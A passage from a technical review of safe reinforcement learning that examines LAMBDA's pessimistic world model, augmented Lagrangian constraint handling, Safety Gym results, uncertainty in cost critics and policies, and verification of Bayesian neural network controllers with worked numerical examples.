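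where R_j and C_j are the reward and cost that network j predicts. The two maxima can come from different networks. If one network predicts that a gap between two obstacles leads quickly to the goal and another predicts a collision there, the agent takes the reward from the first and the cost from the second. Optimism about reward draws the agent towards places it knows little about, and pessimism about cost keeps it away from those that might be harmful.

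Algorithm 1 in the paper simulates one trajectory for each draw instead of averaging several, so randomness in the system widens the spread of the five estimates. In the previous section's example, the standard deviation was 3 between networks and 4 between episodes. With those values, the highest of five estimates is on average 5.8 above the mean, compared with the 3.5 warranted by the networks' disagreement alone.

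More data does not remove the excess. If the agent learns enough to reduce the networks' standard deviation from 3 to 0.5, the margin should fall to about 0.6, but with single rollouts it falls only to 4.7. For cost, the error makes the agent too careful in noisy situations that it understands well. For reward, it makes the agent overvalue actions with noisy outcomes, because the highest of five noisy rewards tends to be higher than the highest of five steady ones with the same average. Averaging 16 rollouts per network would largely prevent this, but would require 16 times as much simulation.

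#### Critics and discounting

The simulated trajectories are much shorter than an episode, so critics estimate the reward and cost that come later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAMBDA trains its critics on the best reward and the worst cost from the draws. The critics' outputs then enter the next round of estimates, so the optimism about reward and the pessimism about cost accumulate.

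To see how far, suppose that a rollout covers 15 decisions, that taking the maximum adds 0.5 to its cost, and that each later decision counts 0.995 times as much as the one before. The cost after the rollout has a weight of 0.995¹⁵, or 0.93, and already includes the same kind of excess. Once the critic settles, its estimate is too high by 0.5/(1 − 0.93), which is about 7. (LAMBDA mixes estimates over several rollout lengths, so the real figure would differ.)

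Discounting, by contrast, loosens the constraint as written. The paper compares an average of discounted cost estimates with d, a limit on the undiscounted total. LAMBDA repeats every action twice, so an episode of 1,000 steps has 500 decisions. A policy that reaches the limit of 25 at a steady rate has a cost of 0.05 per decision. With the same discount factor of 0.995, the estimate can't exceed 0.05/0.005 = 10, well below the limit. Unless the implementation rescales the limit, the constraint is too loose, and the pessimistic critic offsets some of this by an amount nobody calculated. LAMBDA's success in staying within 25 is therefore an experimental finding and does not follow from the constraint.

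### The augmented Lagrangian

LAMBDA has to turn "maximise Ĵ subject to Ĵ_c ≤ d" into something that gradient steps can improve. Write Δ = Ĵ_c − d for the amount by which the estimate exceeds the budget. The ordinary Lagrangian is

Ĵ − λΔ

where the multiplier λ ≥ 0 acts as a price on cost. To enforce the constraint exactly, one would choose the worst λ for each policy. A policy within the budget would then have the value Ĵ, because the worst λ is zero. A policy over the budget would have the value minus infinity, because λ could grow without limit. Such an objective gives an unsafe policy no indication of which way to move.

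The augmented Lagrangian solves this by making it expensive for λ to move far from its previous value λₖ:

maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of [Ĵ − λΔ + (λ − λₖ)²/(2μₖ)].

The number μₖ > 0 controls how quickly λ can change. (As and colleagues print the last term without the 2, but their update rules follow only if it is there.) Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the new multiplier:

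λₖ₊₁ = λₖ + μₖΔ, or 0 if that is negative.

Putting this back into the bracket leaves Ĵ − Ψ, with the penalty

Ψ = λₖΔ + ½μₖΔ² if λₖ + μₖΔ ≥ 0

Ψ = −λₖ²/(2μₖ) otherwise.

LAMBDA updates the policy's weights by gradient ascent on Ĵ − Ψ, backpropagating through the simulated trajectory and the world model.

For example, suppose the budget is 25, λₖ = 0.1, μₖ = 0.01, and the highest of the five cost estimates is 35. Then Δ = 10, the penalty is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the new multiplier is 0.2. At this point the agent will give up as much as 0.2 units of reward to reduce the estimated cost by one unit. If the estimate then falls to 20 and stays there, λ falls by 0.05 at each update and reaches zero after four updates. The second form of Ψ then applies, and because it doesn't depend on Δ, the agent maximizes reward alone until its estimated cost rises again.

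The coefficient μₖ also grows during training, which makes the penalty more sensitive to violations later on. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses the same penalty and multiplies μ by 1 + ν at each gradient step, for a small positive ν. With ν = 0.00001, μ would double about every 69,000 steps.

The policy can exceed the budget while the multiplier λ is still adjusting, because λ strengthens the penalty only after the estimated cost is too high. The estimate must also be roughly right. If all five networks miss a danger, the agent will lower λ while the robot continues to hit things.

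### The Safety Gym experiments

As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. In PointGoal1, a simple robot that can turn and move forward must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. PointGoal2 has more obstacles. CarGoal1 replaces the robot with a wheeled car, and DoggoGoal1 replaces it with a four-legged walker. In PointButton1 the robot must press the correct button among moving obstacles, and in PointPush1 it must push a box to the goal.

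Each episode lasted 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25. LAMBDA trained for one to two million steps per task, or 1,000 to 2,000 episodes. As and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds. LAMBDA met the constraint in all six tasks at the end of training.

As and colleagues compared LAMBDA with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a model-free algorithm that solves at every update for a policy change that satisfies the constraint. CPO learned from sensor readings of the robot's surroundings, which give more direct information than images do. To combine tasks with different reward scales, As and colleagues divided each return by that of PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the constraint, so a score of 1 means as much reward as PPO earned.

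| Mean normalised return | LAMBDA | CPO |
|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 1.526 | 0.697 |
| Without DoggoGoal1 | about 0.75 | about 0.98 |
| DoggoGoal1 alone | about 5.4 | about −0.7 |

The last row follows from the other two. LAMBDA's large lead comes entirely from the four-legged robot, on which it earned more than five times as much reward as PPO. Teaching a legged robot to walk from camera images is an achievement, but it has little to do with safety. A ratio to PPO can also become very large on any task where PPO learns little. On the other five tasks, LAMBDA earned about a quarter less reward than CPO. But CPO violated the constraint, so part of its reward came from risks the task did not allow.

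The results are more convincing on data efficiency. As et al. report that LAMBDA is five to ten times as data-efficient as model-free algorithms. They credit the method as a whole, but much of the gain could come from training the policy in a world model, which needs only a single set of weights rather than a distribution over weights.

#### The box-pushing failure

LAMBDA stayed within the budget on PointPush1 but made little progress on the task. As and colleagues attribute this to the robot's limited view. The box blocks the camera while the robot pushes it, so the robot has to remember where the goal and the hazards are. Hogewind and colleagues had the same problem with their image-based agent, and point out that algorithms using sensor readings earned much more reward on this task.

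Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, because SafeDreamer later learned to push the box from images at nearly zero cost, though with a newer world model and a newer version of the benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium. Huang and colleagues observed that the best policy wedges the robot's head into a gap in the middle of the box and pushes quickly. LAMBDA may have failed to discover this technique or to model it accurately. PointPush1 is weak evidence for LAMBDA's safety, since an agent that does little can easily keep its cost low.

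#### Costs during training

The constraint applies to LAMBDA's final policy. Averaged over training, LAMBDA's cost per 1,000 steps was between 34 and 46 in five of the six tasks and 17 in the other, against a budget of 25. Since the final policies met the constraint, some earlier policies in those five tasks must have exceeded the budget by more than the averages did.

More obstacles made the problem worse. In *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, As, Krause and Sukhija (2024) reran LAMBDA as a baseline for its successor CERL and found that it took roughly 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes of unsafe training, to satisfy the constraint. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on another successor, also lists LAMBDA among the methods that do not ensure safety during learning.

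These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a physical robot they would defeat much of the purpose of a pessimistic constraint, which is supposed to protect the system while the model is still poor. LAMBDA begins with random actions, a world model that has almost no data, and no safe policy to fall back on. The Gaussian can't make up for the missing data or safe policy, because five networks with little training may all be wrong about the same hazard.

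### What the ablations isolate

As and colleagues changed one part of LAMBDA at a time to see which parts mattered. To measure how much reward the agent gave up for safety, they removed the constraint from the policy's objective. In several tasks, the agent constrained to a budget of 25 earned about as much reward as the unconstrained one. In another test, they kept the world model but replaced the learned policy with a planner that searches over action sequences and rejects those it predicts to be unsafe. LAMBDA did considerably better. The planner looked only a short way ahead, whereas LAMBDA's critics estimate what happens after the rollout ends.

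The ablation most relevant to Gaussian weights kept the five draws but averaged their estimates instead of taking the maximum. Taking the maximum produced policies that were safer and better at the tasks. Both versions used the same distribution and the same number of networks, so this is evidence that the spread of the draws contains useful information.

The reason for the improvement is less clear. The change affected reward and cost together, so optimism could have increased reward while pessimism improved safety, or one of them could have caused both gains. A less cautious agent might also crash more often and so learn a worse policy. Separate runs, with the maximum for cost only and for reward only, would have distinguished these explanations.

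The maximum is always at least as high as the average, so it tightens the constraint even when the spread is meaningless. Part of that spread is random noise from single rollouts. An equivalent of Kahn and colleagues' constant-penalty test would be to lower LAMBDA's budget by a fixed amount and use the average cost instead of the maximum. If the average with a budget of 20 performed as well as the maximum with a budget of 25, the Gaussian would add little.

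No run replaced SWAG with an ensemble of separately trained networks or with a single network. The ablations therefore support using the highest of several estimates, but they don't show whether a Gaussian is a good source of those estimates. CERL used an ensemble but also changed the constrained optimiser, so the ensemble may not explain its better safety record.

### Image-based agents without a distribution over weights

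Two other agents perform well on these tasks with one set of weights. One is Safe SLAC, by Hogewind and colleagues, which learns a latent model from images but trains its policy and critics on real experience instead of model rollouts. On the same six tasks, with three seeds, it earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 and found safe policies on nearly all tasks. On PointGoal2 it needed about 40 per cent more data to match LAMBDA, then continued to improve, while LAMBDA's reward had levelled off before one million steps.

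Hogewind and colleagues attribute this plateau to LAMBDA's pessimism. Its policies incur less cost than the budget allows, and a less cautious agent could use the rest of the budget to earn more reward. The explanation fits the inflated margins described earlier, though they did not test it by making LAMBDA less pessimistic. The five draws also take time. Training for a million steps on PointGoal1 took LAMBDA 13 hours and 20 minutes and Safe SLAC 10 hours and 14 minutes on the same hardware, and LAMBDA's figure includes the rollouts as well as the sampling.

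On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC's average cost was slightly over the limit. Hogewind and colleagues fixed this by tripling the learning rate of the multiplier, but that also lowered the reward. They also found that the cost critic's estimates were too biased to set the multiplier, so they used the real cost of each training episode instead. LAMBDA sets its multiplier from predicted costs, so it depends more on an accurate model. Real costs can correct an inaccurate model, but only after the robot has caused the harm.

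SafeDreamer is closer to LAMBDA in design. One of its variants trains a policy on rollouts with the same augmented Lagrangian but uses a world model with a single set of weights. Over five image-based tasks, with two million steps and five runs each, Huang and colleagues report rewards similar to LAMBDA's at 94.3 per cent lower cost. They built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3, a much improved version of LAMBDA's world model, and aimed for nearly zero cost. A budget of 25 gives an agent no incentive to reduce cost that far, so the lower target may explain some of the difference.

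In SafeDreamer's ablations, image reconstruction quality and latent state size had a large effect on cost. This suggests that at least part of LAMBDA's remaining cost comes from a world model that represents hazards poorly, which drawing more networks from the same Gaussian would not fix. Nobody has yet combined the newer world model with SWAG and compared it with the same model using a single set of weights. That comparison would measure what the Gaussian contributes.

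## Gaussian weights in collision predictors, cost critics and policies

LAMBDA puts its Gaussian over the weights of a world model, but many agents have no world model. They estimate danger directly with a collision predictor or a cost critic, and some methods apply pessimism to the weights of the policy itself. The same formulas can fit a Gaussian to any of these networks, but what the Gaussian means depends on what the network learned from. A collision predictor learns from labels that come from the real system, a cost critic generates part of its own training targets, and a policy has no correct outputs to learn from.

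### A collision predictor with Gaussian weights

Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one time step at a time, to predict whether a robot's next move will lead to a collision. Each weight has its own Gaussian, fitted with probabilistic backpropagation, which Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) introduced in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. This method calculates the mean and variance of the network's output in one pass, without sampling.

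#### Passing means and variances through the layers

Take a weight with mean m and variance v, and an input to it with mean m_z and variance v_z. If the two are independent, their product has mean m × m_z and variance

m² v_z + v m_z² + v v_z.

The first term comes from uncertainty about the input, the second from uncertainty about the weight, and the third from both varying at once. Adding the means and variances over all incoming connections gives the mean and variance of a unit's total input, which the program treats as Gaussian. The program then uses exact formulas to compute the mean and variance of the ReLU unit's output, and passes on a Gaussian with those two values, although the true output is not Gaussian. For example, an input with mean 0 and variance 1 becomes an output with mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The program repeats these steps for each layer through to the output.

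The resulting Gaussian gives some probability Z to the observed label. The program computes how log Z changes with each weight's mean and variance, and updates them by

m ← m + v × ∂log Z/∂m

v ← v − v² × [(∂log Z/∂m)² − 2 ∂log Z/∂v].

These rules have no learning rate. If Z is exact, they give the mean and variance that Bayes' rule would give that weight after one more observation. In the one-weight model from earlier, the observation at x = 1 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.2, and the observation at x = 2 reduces it to 1/21, the same value that the Laplace approximation and variational training gave.

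A second pass over the same two observations would reduce the variance further, to 1/41, because the rules treat every example as new. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp trained for 27 epochs on samples from one growing pool of experience, so their variances may be too small.

The method also ignores correlations between weights. In the two-sensor model, a single pass gives an epistemic standard deviation of 2.3 for both the unfamiliar reading (3, −3) and the familiar reading (3, 3). The correct values are 4.2 and 0.66. For the unfamiliar reading, 2.3 is still well below the correct value, but it is closer than the diagonal Laplace approximation's 0.93.

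#### The collision test

Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp simulated two agents that start face to face and must pass each other. One is the robot and the other is a moving obstacle. The network receives the last eight observations of both agents' positions and velocities, along with a proposed heading. At each step the controller compares 11 headings and chooses the one with the lowest value of

200 V + 25 P + 3 D

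where P is the predicted collision probability, V its variance and D the distance to the goal. During training the obstacle cooperates by moving out of the way. For the tests they started it at random positions and made it drive straight to its goal.

They compared this network with the method of Lütjens and colleagues, which runs 20 dropout passes through each of five networks. With the cooperative obstacle, the Gaussian network had no collisions, false alarms or missed collisions. With the uncooperative one, it made some errors but still had fewer collisions and false alarms than the dropout ensemble, and the robot left more room when passing. The table gives the average variance each method predicted.

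| Test condition | Gaussian weights | Dropout ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative obstacle | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative obstacle | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative, with sensor noise | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Uncooperative, five of eight observations missing | 0.039 | 0.007 |

The Gaussian network's variance rises with each departure from the training conditions, as it should. Benatan and Pyzer-Knapp conclude that this made the robot more cautious. But for the uncooperative obstacle alone, the average rise is only 0.001, which adds 0.2 to the controller's cost. A rise of less than one percentage point in the collision probability would add as much. The variances differed widely between predictions, so a few headings may have had much larger penalties. However, the Gaussian network also predicted collisions better, and this alone could explain the safer driving. A run without the variance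 term would have separated the two effects.

The variance also did not increase enough to match the errors. The average log-likelihood, a score that falls when errors are large relative to the variance, dropped from 0.7 in training conditions to −8.8 with missing observations. The dropout ensemble scored far worse, at −67 with missing observations and below −60,000 in the other conditions, because its variances were often close to zero.

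The savings in computation are clearer. A prediction took 29.7 milliseconds, compared with 119.8 for the dropout ensemble when its passes ran sequentially, and training took 27 epochs instead of 210. Running the passes in parallel would close much of the time gap but wouldn't reduce the ensemble's total computation.

### A critic's targets are not independent data

A collision label records something that happened. A cost critic could likewise learn from the total cost of finished episodes, but these totals are noisy, and they describe the policy that was in use at the time. Most critics therefore learn from a target that is available after a single step:

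y = c + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the observed cost, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the critic's estimate of the cost that will follow from the next state and action. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, set out the probabilistic reading of this loss. If each target is a Gaussian observation centred on the critic's prediction, with variance σ², and the prior over the critic's weights φ is a Gaussian with precision ν, then the negative log posterior is

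U(φ) = sum over i of (yᵢ − Q_φ(sᵢ, aᵢ))² / (2σ²) + ½ν‖φ‖² + constant.

This has the same form as the loss used in the Laplace approximation, so any of the earlier methods could fit a Gaussian to it. But the formula treats every target as a separate measurement of the true future cost.

Suppose that state A always leads to state B at no cost, and that the agent has made this move 100 times. Its newest policy takes an action at B that the agent has rarely tried. The critic estimates the cost of that action at 5, with a true standard deviation of 3. Ignoring the discount, all 100 targets for A equal 5. With σ = 1 and a weak prior, the fitted Gaussian gives the cost from A a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. But the cost from A is the same as the cost from B, so its standard deviation should also be 3. Adding two standard deviations to the estimate gives 5.2 instead of 11, so with a budget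 of 10 the agent would wrongly accept a route through A. If the estimate at B later rises to 8, all 100 targets rise with it, although the agent has observed nothing new at A.

*Bayesian Bellman Operators* (Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson, 2021) shows that when a critic is trained on its own estimates, such a posterior is over the Bellman operator and not over the true values. The Bellman operator is the rule that turns a value estimate into the average one-step target, given the true dynamics. In the example, 0.1 is a reasonable uncertainty about the average target at A, given the current estimate at B, but it is not the uncertainty that a safety constraint needs. Fellows and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior converges to the true operator, or the closest one the model can represent, as the amount of data grows without limit. This result is of little help to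 an agent that must stay safe while it still has few data.

One remedy is to pass uncertainty backwards between states in the same way as cost. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) trains an uncertainty estimate on targets that combine the local uncertainty at each step with the estimated uncertainty at the next state. In the example, A would then inherit the standard deviation of 3 from B. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration* (2020) proves that a Gaussian with independent weights cannot in general keep the uncertainty at each state consistent with that at the states that follow, because it has too few adjustable variances for all the state-action pairs. An accurate estimate would need a full posterior over the weights, which is often infeasible.

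Some methods fit a posterior over a critic's weights. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) samples a value network's weights from an approximate posterior based on the Fisher information, to help the agent decide what to explore. If the uncertainty estimate is too small, such an agent explores too little, while an agent that uses the estimate in a cost constraint can cause harm.

### Noisy gradient steps instead of a fitted Gaussian

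Ishfaq, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable and Practical*, argue that a Gaussian is "not a good surrogate in most practical settings" for the posterior over a value function. They sample instead with Langevin Monte Carlo, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that adds random noise to every gradient step:

φ ← φ − η∇U(φ) + √(2η) ξ

where η is the step size and ξ a vector of standard normal numbers. The gradient pulls the weights towards a good fit and the noise pushes them away. The method needs no covariance matrix, and the weights can follow a curved valley that a Gaussian would leave. Ishfaq, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Langevin Soft Actor-Critic*, extended the approach to tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot's joints.

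Keswani and colleagues took their optimiser from that algorithm and added a safety constraint. They say they use noisy steps because exact posterior sampling is intractable for a deep network, and because the noise helps the critics escape narrow minima and stay different from one another. They did not test a fitted Gaussian. Noisy steps also do not solve the problem of self-generated targets. Even a perfect sampler would give the cost from A a standard deviation of 0.1, because U implies that value.

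The SL-SAC algorithm adds noise only to its six reward critics. Its single cost critic has ordinary fixed weights and outputs quantiles of the future cost. The policy's objective penalises the conditional value at risk for the worst half of these outcomes. The spread of the quantiles represents only aleatoric uncertainty, so it does not indicate whether the critic was trained on enough data. Keswani and colleagues also tried noisy updates on the cost critic, but its estimates oscillated more and converged more slowly, and on one task the agent did not stay safe later in training.

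Even for the reward critics, the samples are far from the posterior. By the formula for U, a posterior based on a million transitions with σ = 1 would need noise with 200 times the variance that SL-SAC uses. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that their update is not an exact sampler. They chose it because it performed better than the version closer to the theory, which caused temporary spikes in cost.

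The SL-SAC experiments covered ten simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with five seeds each. SL-SAC's average cost was below the budget of 25 in all ten tasks, and it had the lowest cost of the six methods in seven, tying in one of them. In four tasks, all of which involved running under a speed limit, it also earned the highest reward of any method within the budget. In the four navigation tasks, at least one other safe method earned more. In a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1, none of the methods stayed within the budget.

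Replacing the noisy optimiser with AdamW lowered the reward and made the cost more variable. The swap changed both the noise and the direction of each step, so it does not show that sampling caused the noisy optimiser's better results.

Keswani and colleagues also prove that if the cost critic's quantiles have a root-mean-square error of e, its estimate of the average over the worst half is wrong by at most 1.41e. To allow for an error of 2, the budget would have to be lowered from 25 to about 22. They leave it at 25 because the critic's training loss soon becomes small, which they take as a sign that its estimates are close to the true costs. But the loss compares the critic with its own targets, so in the example above, the loss at A would be zero even if the estimate at B were badly wrong. SL-SAC has a better safeguard in that, like Safe SLAC, it adjusts the multiplier on cost using the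 real costs of recent episodes.

### Pessimism about the policy's own weights

Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, apply pessimism to the policy. Their method changes how an existing algorithm computes its updates. Let θ be the policy's weights and L an estimate of how much a nearby policy would improve on the current one, counting reward minus a multiple of cost. Each update has four steps:

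1. Compute g, the gradient of L at θ.
2. Find the small change ε that lowers L the most, while the new policy's action probabilities stay within a Kullback-Leibler divergence δ of the current ones.
3. Compute the gradient again at θ + ε.
4. Return to θ and update it with this second gradient.

To a close approximation, the divergence in step 2 is ½εᵀFε, where F is the policy's Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the weights alters the actions. The solution is then

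ε = −√(2δ / (gᵀF⁻¹g)) F⁻¹g.

Suppose there are two weights with g = (1, 1), and the first affects the actions much more strongly, so F has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. With δ = 0.0001, the most common setting in the experiments, ε is about (−0.0001, −0.014). SHAPO moves the second weight 100 times as far because changing it has little effect on the actions in the states visited so far.

Mani and colleagues analyse a policy that draws its action from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With δ = 0.005, a harmful action three standard deviations from the mean has about 30 per cent more influence on the update than usual, and an equally rare beneficial action has about 24 per cent less. With δ = 0.0001, both effects shrink to about 4 per cent.

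#### A neighbourhood, not a fitted distribution

SHAPO does not need a Gaussian over weights. It never draws a network or estimates a posterior, and it uses only the neighbourhood of θ that F and δ define. The Gaussian appears in the interpretation. Mani and colleagues suppose that the policy's weights have the distribution N(θ, F⁻¹/n), where n is the number of independent samples behind them. They then prove that, if L is approximately linear near θ, θ + ε is the most probable weight vector among those whose performance is in the worst share α of this distribution, provided that

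δ = z²/(2n)

where z is the α-quantile of a standard normal distribution. The two descriptions agree because the Gaussian's contours have the same shape as the neighbourhood.

With δ = 0.0001, the worst 5 per cent corresponds to about 13,500 samples, but SHAPO normally keeps δ fixed while data accumulate. If every step counted as a sample, the same δ would correspond to the worst third after 1,000 steps and to a point 45 standard deviations below the mean after 10 million, so the agent would be least pessimistic when it had the least data. Mani and colleagues defend this by arguing that strong early pessimism would suppress exploration, and they note that the true n is unknown because steps are correlated. They also tried holding α fixed and reducing δ over time. Both this version and the one with fixed δ beat the unmodified algorithm, and values of α as different as 0.01 and 0.4 worked well,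 so the results do not depend on taking the Gaussian literally.

A Gaussian over a policy's weights also has an odd meaning. It would be the right posterior for an observer who had watched n of the agent's actions and was trying to infer its weights. But the agent already has those weights, and its uncertainty is about what its actions will cause.

#### Results

Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several constrained algorithms and tested them on two Safety Gym navigation tasks and two simulated walkers, where each fall counted as a violation. Over five seeds, SHAPO improved safety, reward or both in every comparison. It reduced the worst episode costs as well as the average. Training time on one navigation task rose from 85 to 100 minutes. The comparison favours SHAPO somewhat, because they tuned its two extra settings but kept the published settings for the original algorithms.

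Perturbing only the policy's weights made the agents much safer, but perturbing only the critic's weights did not and sometimes raised the cost, since squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of cost equally. A neighbourhood shaped by the Fisher matrix also worked better than one that treated all weights alike. These results are good evidence that the update helps, but the benefit could come from robustness to small changes in the policy, with no link to missing data. Mani and colleagues did not measure whether the perturbation had more effect in states the agent had rarely visited.

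### What each network's uncertainty covers

If a car has driven only on dry roads and approaches a junction in the rain, networks drawn from a Gaussian over a world model's weights can predict different stopping distances. The agent can use these networks to compare any braking plans.

A collision predictor can represent uncertainty about whether a plan will end in a crash, but it does not separate uncertainty about the tyres from uncertainty about the other drivers. Its labels also depend on how the car drove after each decision, so they become less relevant as the policy changes.

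A cost critic estimates costs over a longer period than a collision predictor does, but it can still miss uncertainty about the road ahead. Suppose a wet stretch begins three decisions from now. If the Gaussian over the critic's weights is fitted to its squared error, the critic's predictions can have a narrow spread at the current state, because the road before the wet stretch is familiar. Uncertainty about the wet stretch affects the current decision only if the training method propagates it back to earlier states.

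A distribution over policy weights may fail to reveal a danger. If all the nearby policies brake at almost the same point, they will choose nearly the same actions, but none of them contains any information about whether the car will stop in time. The distribution can also indicate risk when the designers know the dynamics exactly. On a cliff road, for example, a slight change to the steering weights could send the car over the edge. SHAPO would then usefully move learning away from such fragile policies, but no amount of further data about the road would make those policies less fragile.

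## Proving safety from a distribution over weights

A pessimistic constraint tests a policy on a few networks drawn from the Gaussian. A proof of safety must also cover the networks the agent did not draw. Because a Gaussian has unbounded support, these networks can have weights at any distance from the mean and can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a controller has Gaussian weights, and in some state its action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If actions beyond ±1 are unsafe, each draw has a chance of about 6 in 10 million of producing one. A controller that draws new weights 50 times a second would then act unsafely about once in every ten hours it spends in such states. Better training can move the mean or narrow the spread, but it cannot reduce the chance to zero.

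In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) therefore describe these networks as usually unsafe by default. They also argue that a 99.9 per cent guarantee is too weak for a vehicle with millions of copies on the road.

### A box around the mean

One remedy is to cut off the Gaussian's tails. The designer chooses an interval around the mean of each weight, and together these intervals form a box in weight space. A program then tries to prove that every network in the box is safe. If it succeeds, the controller discards any sampled weights that fall outside the box.

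The box must be wide to hold most of the Gaussian's probability when the network has many weights. If the weights are independent, the probability of the box is the product of the probabilities that each weight lies in its interval. A single weight lies within three standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. For 10,000 weights, a box that extends three standard deviations either side of the mean has probability 0.9973^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻¹², because a typical draw has about 27 weights outside their intervals.

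| Half-width of the box | Chance that one weight is outside | Chance that all 10,000 are inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s.d. | 4.6% | about 10⁻²⁰² |
| 3 s.d. | 0.27% | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 4 s.d. | 0.006% | 53% |
| 5 s.d. | 0.00006% | 99.4% |

A box of ±5 standard deviations holds nearly all the draws, but it is much harder to prove safe. It includes networks in which every weight is five standard deviations from its mean in the worst direction, which the Gaussian almost never produces. Suppose a unit has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and each of its weights has a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors largely cancel when the weights are drawn from the Gaussian, so the unit's total input has a standard deviation of 1, but the box allows that total to be off by 50. Later layers can magnify the error, so the proof may fail even if almost every network the agent would draw is safe.

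A box also ignores correlations between weights. In the two-sensor model, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.72, but the standard deviation of their sum is only 0.22. A box of ±2 standard deviations on each weight includes networks whose sum is 2.9 from its mean, or 13 times its standard deviation. The proof must cover these networks even though the data practically rule them out.

### Checking every network in the box

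Lechner and colleagues put a Gaussian distribution over a policy's weights and assume that the system's dynamics are known exactly. To check a box in weight space, they write down the conditions under which a network in the box would be unsafe, then use a solver to determine whether any values satisfy them all.

Let z be the outputs of one layer, which are never negative because the units are ReLUs. Let Mᵢ be the mean weight from input i to a unit in the next layer, m the unit's mean bias, and ε the half-width of the box. The unit's total input a can then take any value in the range

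Σ (Mᵢ − ε) zᵢ + m − ε ≤ a ≤ Σ (Mᵢ + ε) zᵢ + m + ε.

The solver gets one such condition for every unit, along with the rule that the unit's output is a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The first layer needs a slightly longer condition because a state variable can be negative, in which case a larger weight lowers the total. Two more conditions require the input to be a permitted state and the output to be unsafe.

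For example, consider a network with a single unit, a mean weight of 1 and a mean bias of 0. The input is between 0 and 2, and any output above 3 is unsafe. With ε = 0.2, the largest output is 1.2 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.6, so the conditions have no solution and every network in the box is safe. With ε = 0.4, the solver finds a counterexample, since an input of 2, a weight of 1.4 and a bias of 0.4 give an output of 3.2. The largest box that passes has ε = 1/3. Lechner and colleagues search for the largest box by starting with a small ε and increasing it until the proof fails or time runs out.

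The test is provably exact, meaning the conditions have a solution if and only if the box contains an unsafe network. It is exact because each unit has its own weights, so the units can reach any combination of values within their ranges. The ReLU rule isn't linear, so the solver gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. In the worst case, the number of on-off combinations doubles with every unit.

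### A certificate for unlimited time

A single safe action does not ensure that the next state is safe too, and simulation can only cover a finite number of steps. Lechner and colleagues therefore look for an invariant, a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every state in which the system may start.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the box leads to another state in the set.

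A system that starts inside such a set can never leave it, even if the controller draws new weights at every step, because the third property holds for every network in the box.

Suppose the state x follows x′ = 2x + u and the policy is u = −wx, where w has a mean of 1.5. Then x′ = (2 − w)x. The system starts with |x| at most 0.6 and is unsafe if |x| reaches 1.2. If ε = 0.5, the box of weights within ε of the mean runs from 1 to 2, so |x| never grows and the starting set is itself an invariant. If ε = 0.6, the box includes w = 0.9, which multiplies x by 1.1 at each step, so the system can reach an unsafe state after eight steps.

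In larger problems the invariant has a complicated shape, so Lechner and colleagues train a second network to represent it. This network has fixed weights, and the invariant is the set of states for which its output is zero or more. They first train it on examples of starting and unsafe states. The solver then searches for a state inside the set from which some network in the box leads outside. If it finds one, they add it to the training data, retrain and search again. If it finds none, and the set also passes the other two checks, the proof is complete. The proof doesn't rely on the training being correct, since the solver checks the final version of the second network everywhere.

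#### Results on three small systems

The tests used an unstable linear system, a pendulum that must stay upright, and an agent that must dodge an oncoming intruder. The dynamics were piecewise linear so that the solver could handle them. The policies had two or three inputs, 16 hidden units and one or three outputs. Each policy had two versions, one in which only the weights into the output layer were random and one in which all the weights were. The table gives the widest box that Lechner and colleagues proved safe. The share of the Gaussian inside each box can be calculated from the network sizes if the weights are independent.

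| Task | Random weights and biases | Half-width proved | Share of the Gaussian inside | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 17 | 2 s.d. | 45% | 760 s |
| Linear system | 65 | 0.5 s.d. | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ | 96 s |
| Pendulum | 17 | 2 s.d. | 45% | 40 s |
| Pendulum | 65 | 1.5 s.d. | 0.009% | 877 s |
| Collision avoidance | 51 | 2 s.d. | 9% | 154 s |
| Collision avoidance | 115 | 1.5 s.d. | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 225 s |

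Without retraining on counterexamples, the proof succeeded in only one of the six cases, and only for a box of ±0.2 standard deviations. The collision task also needed extra training examples, which were random states that the program had labelled by simulating what happened next.

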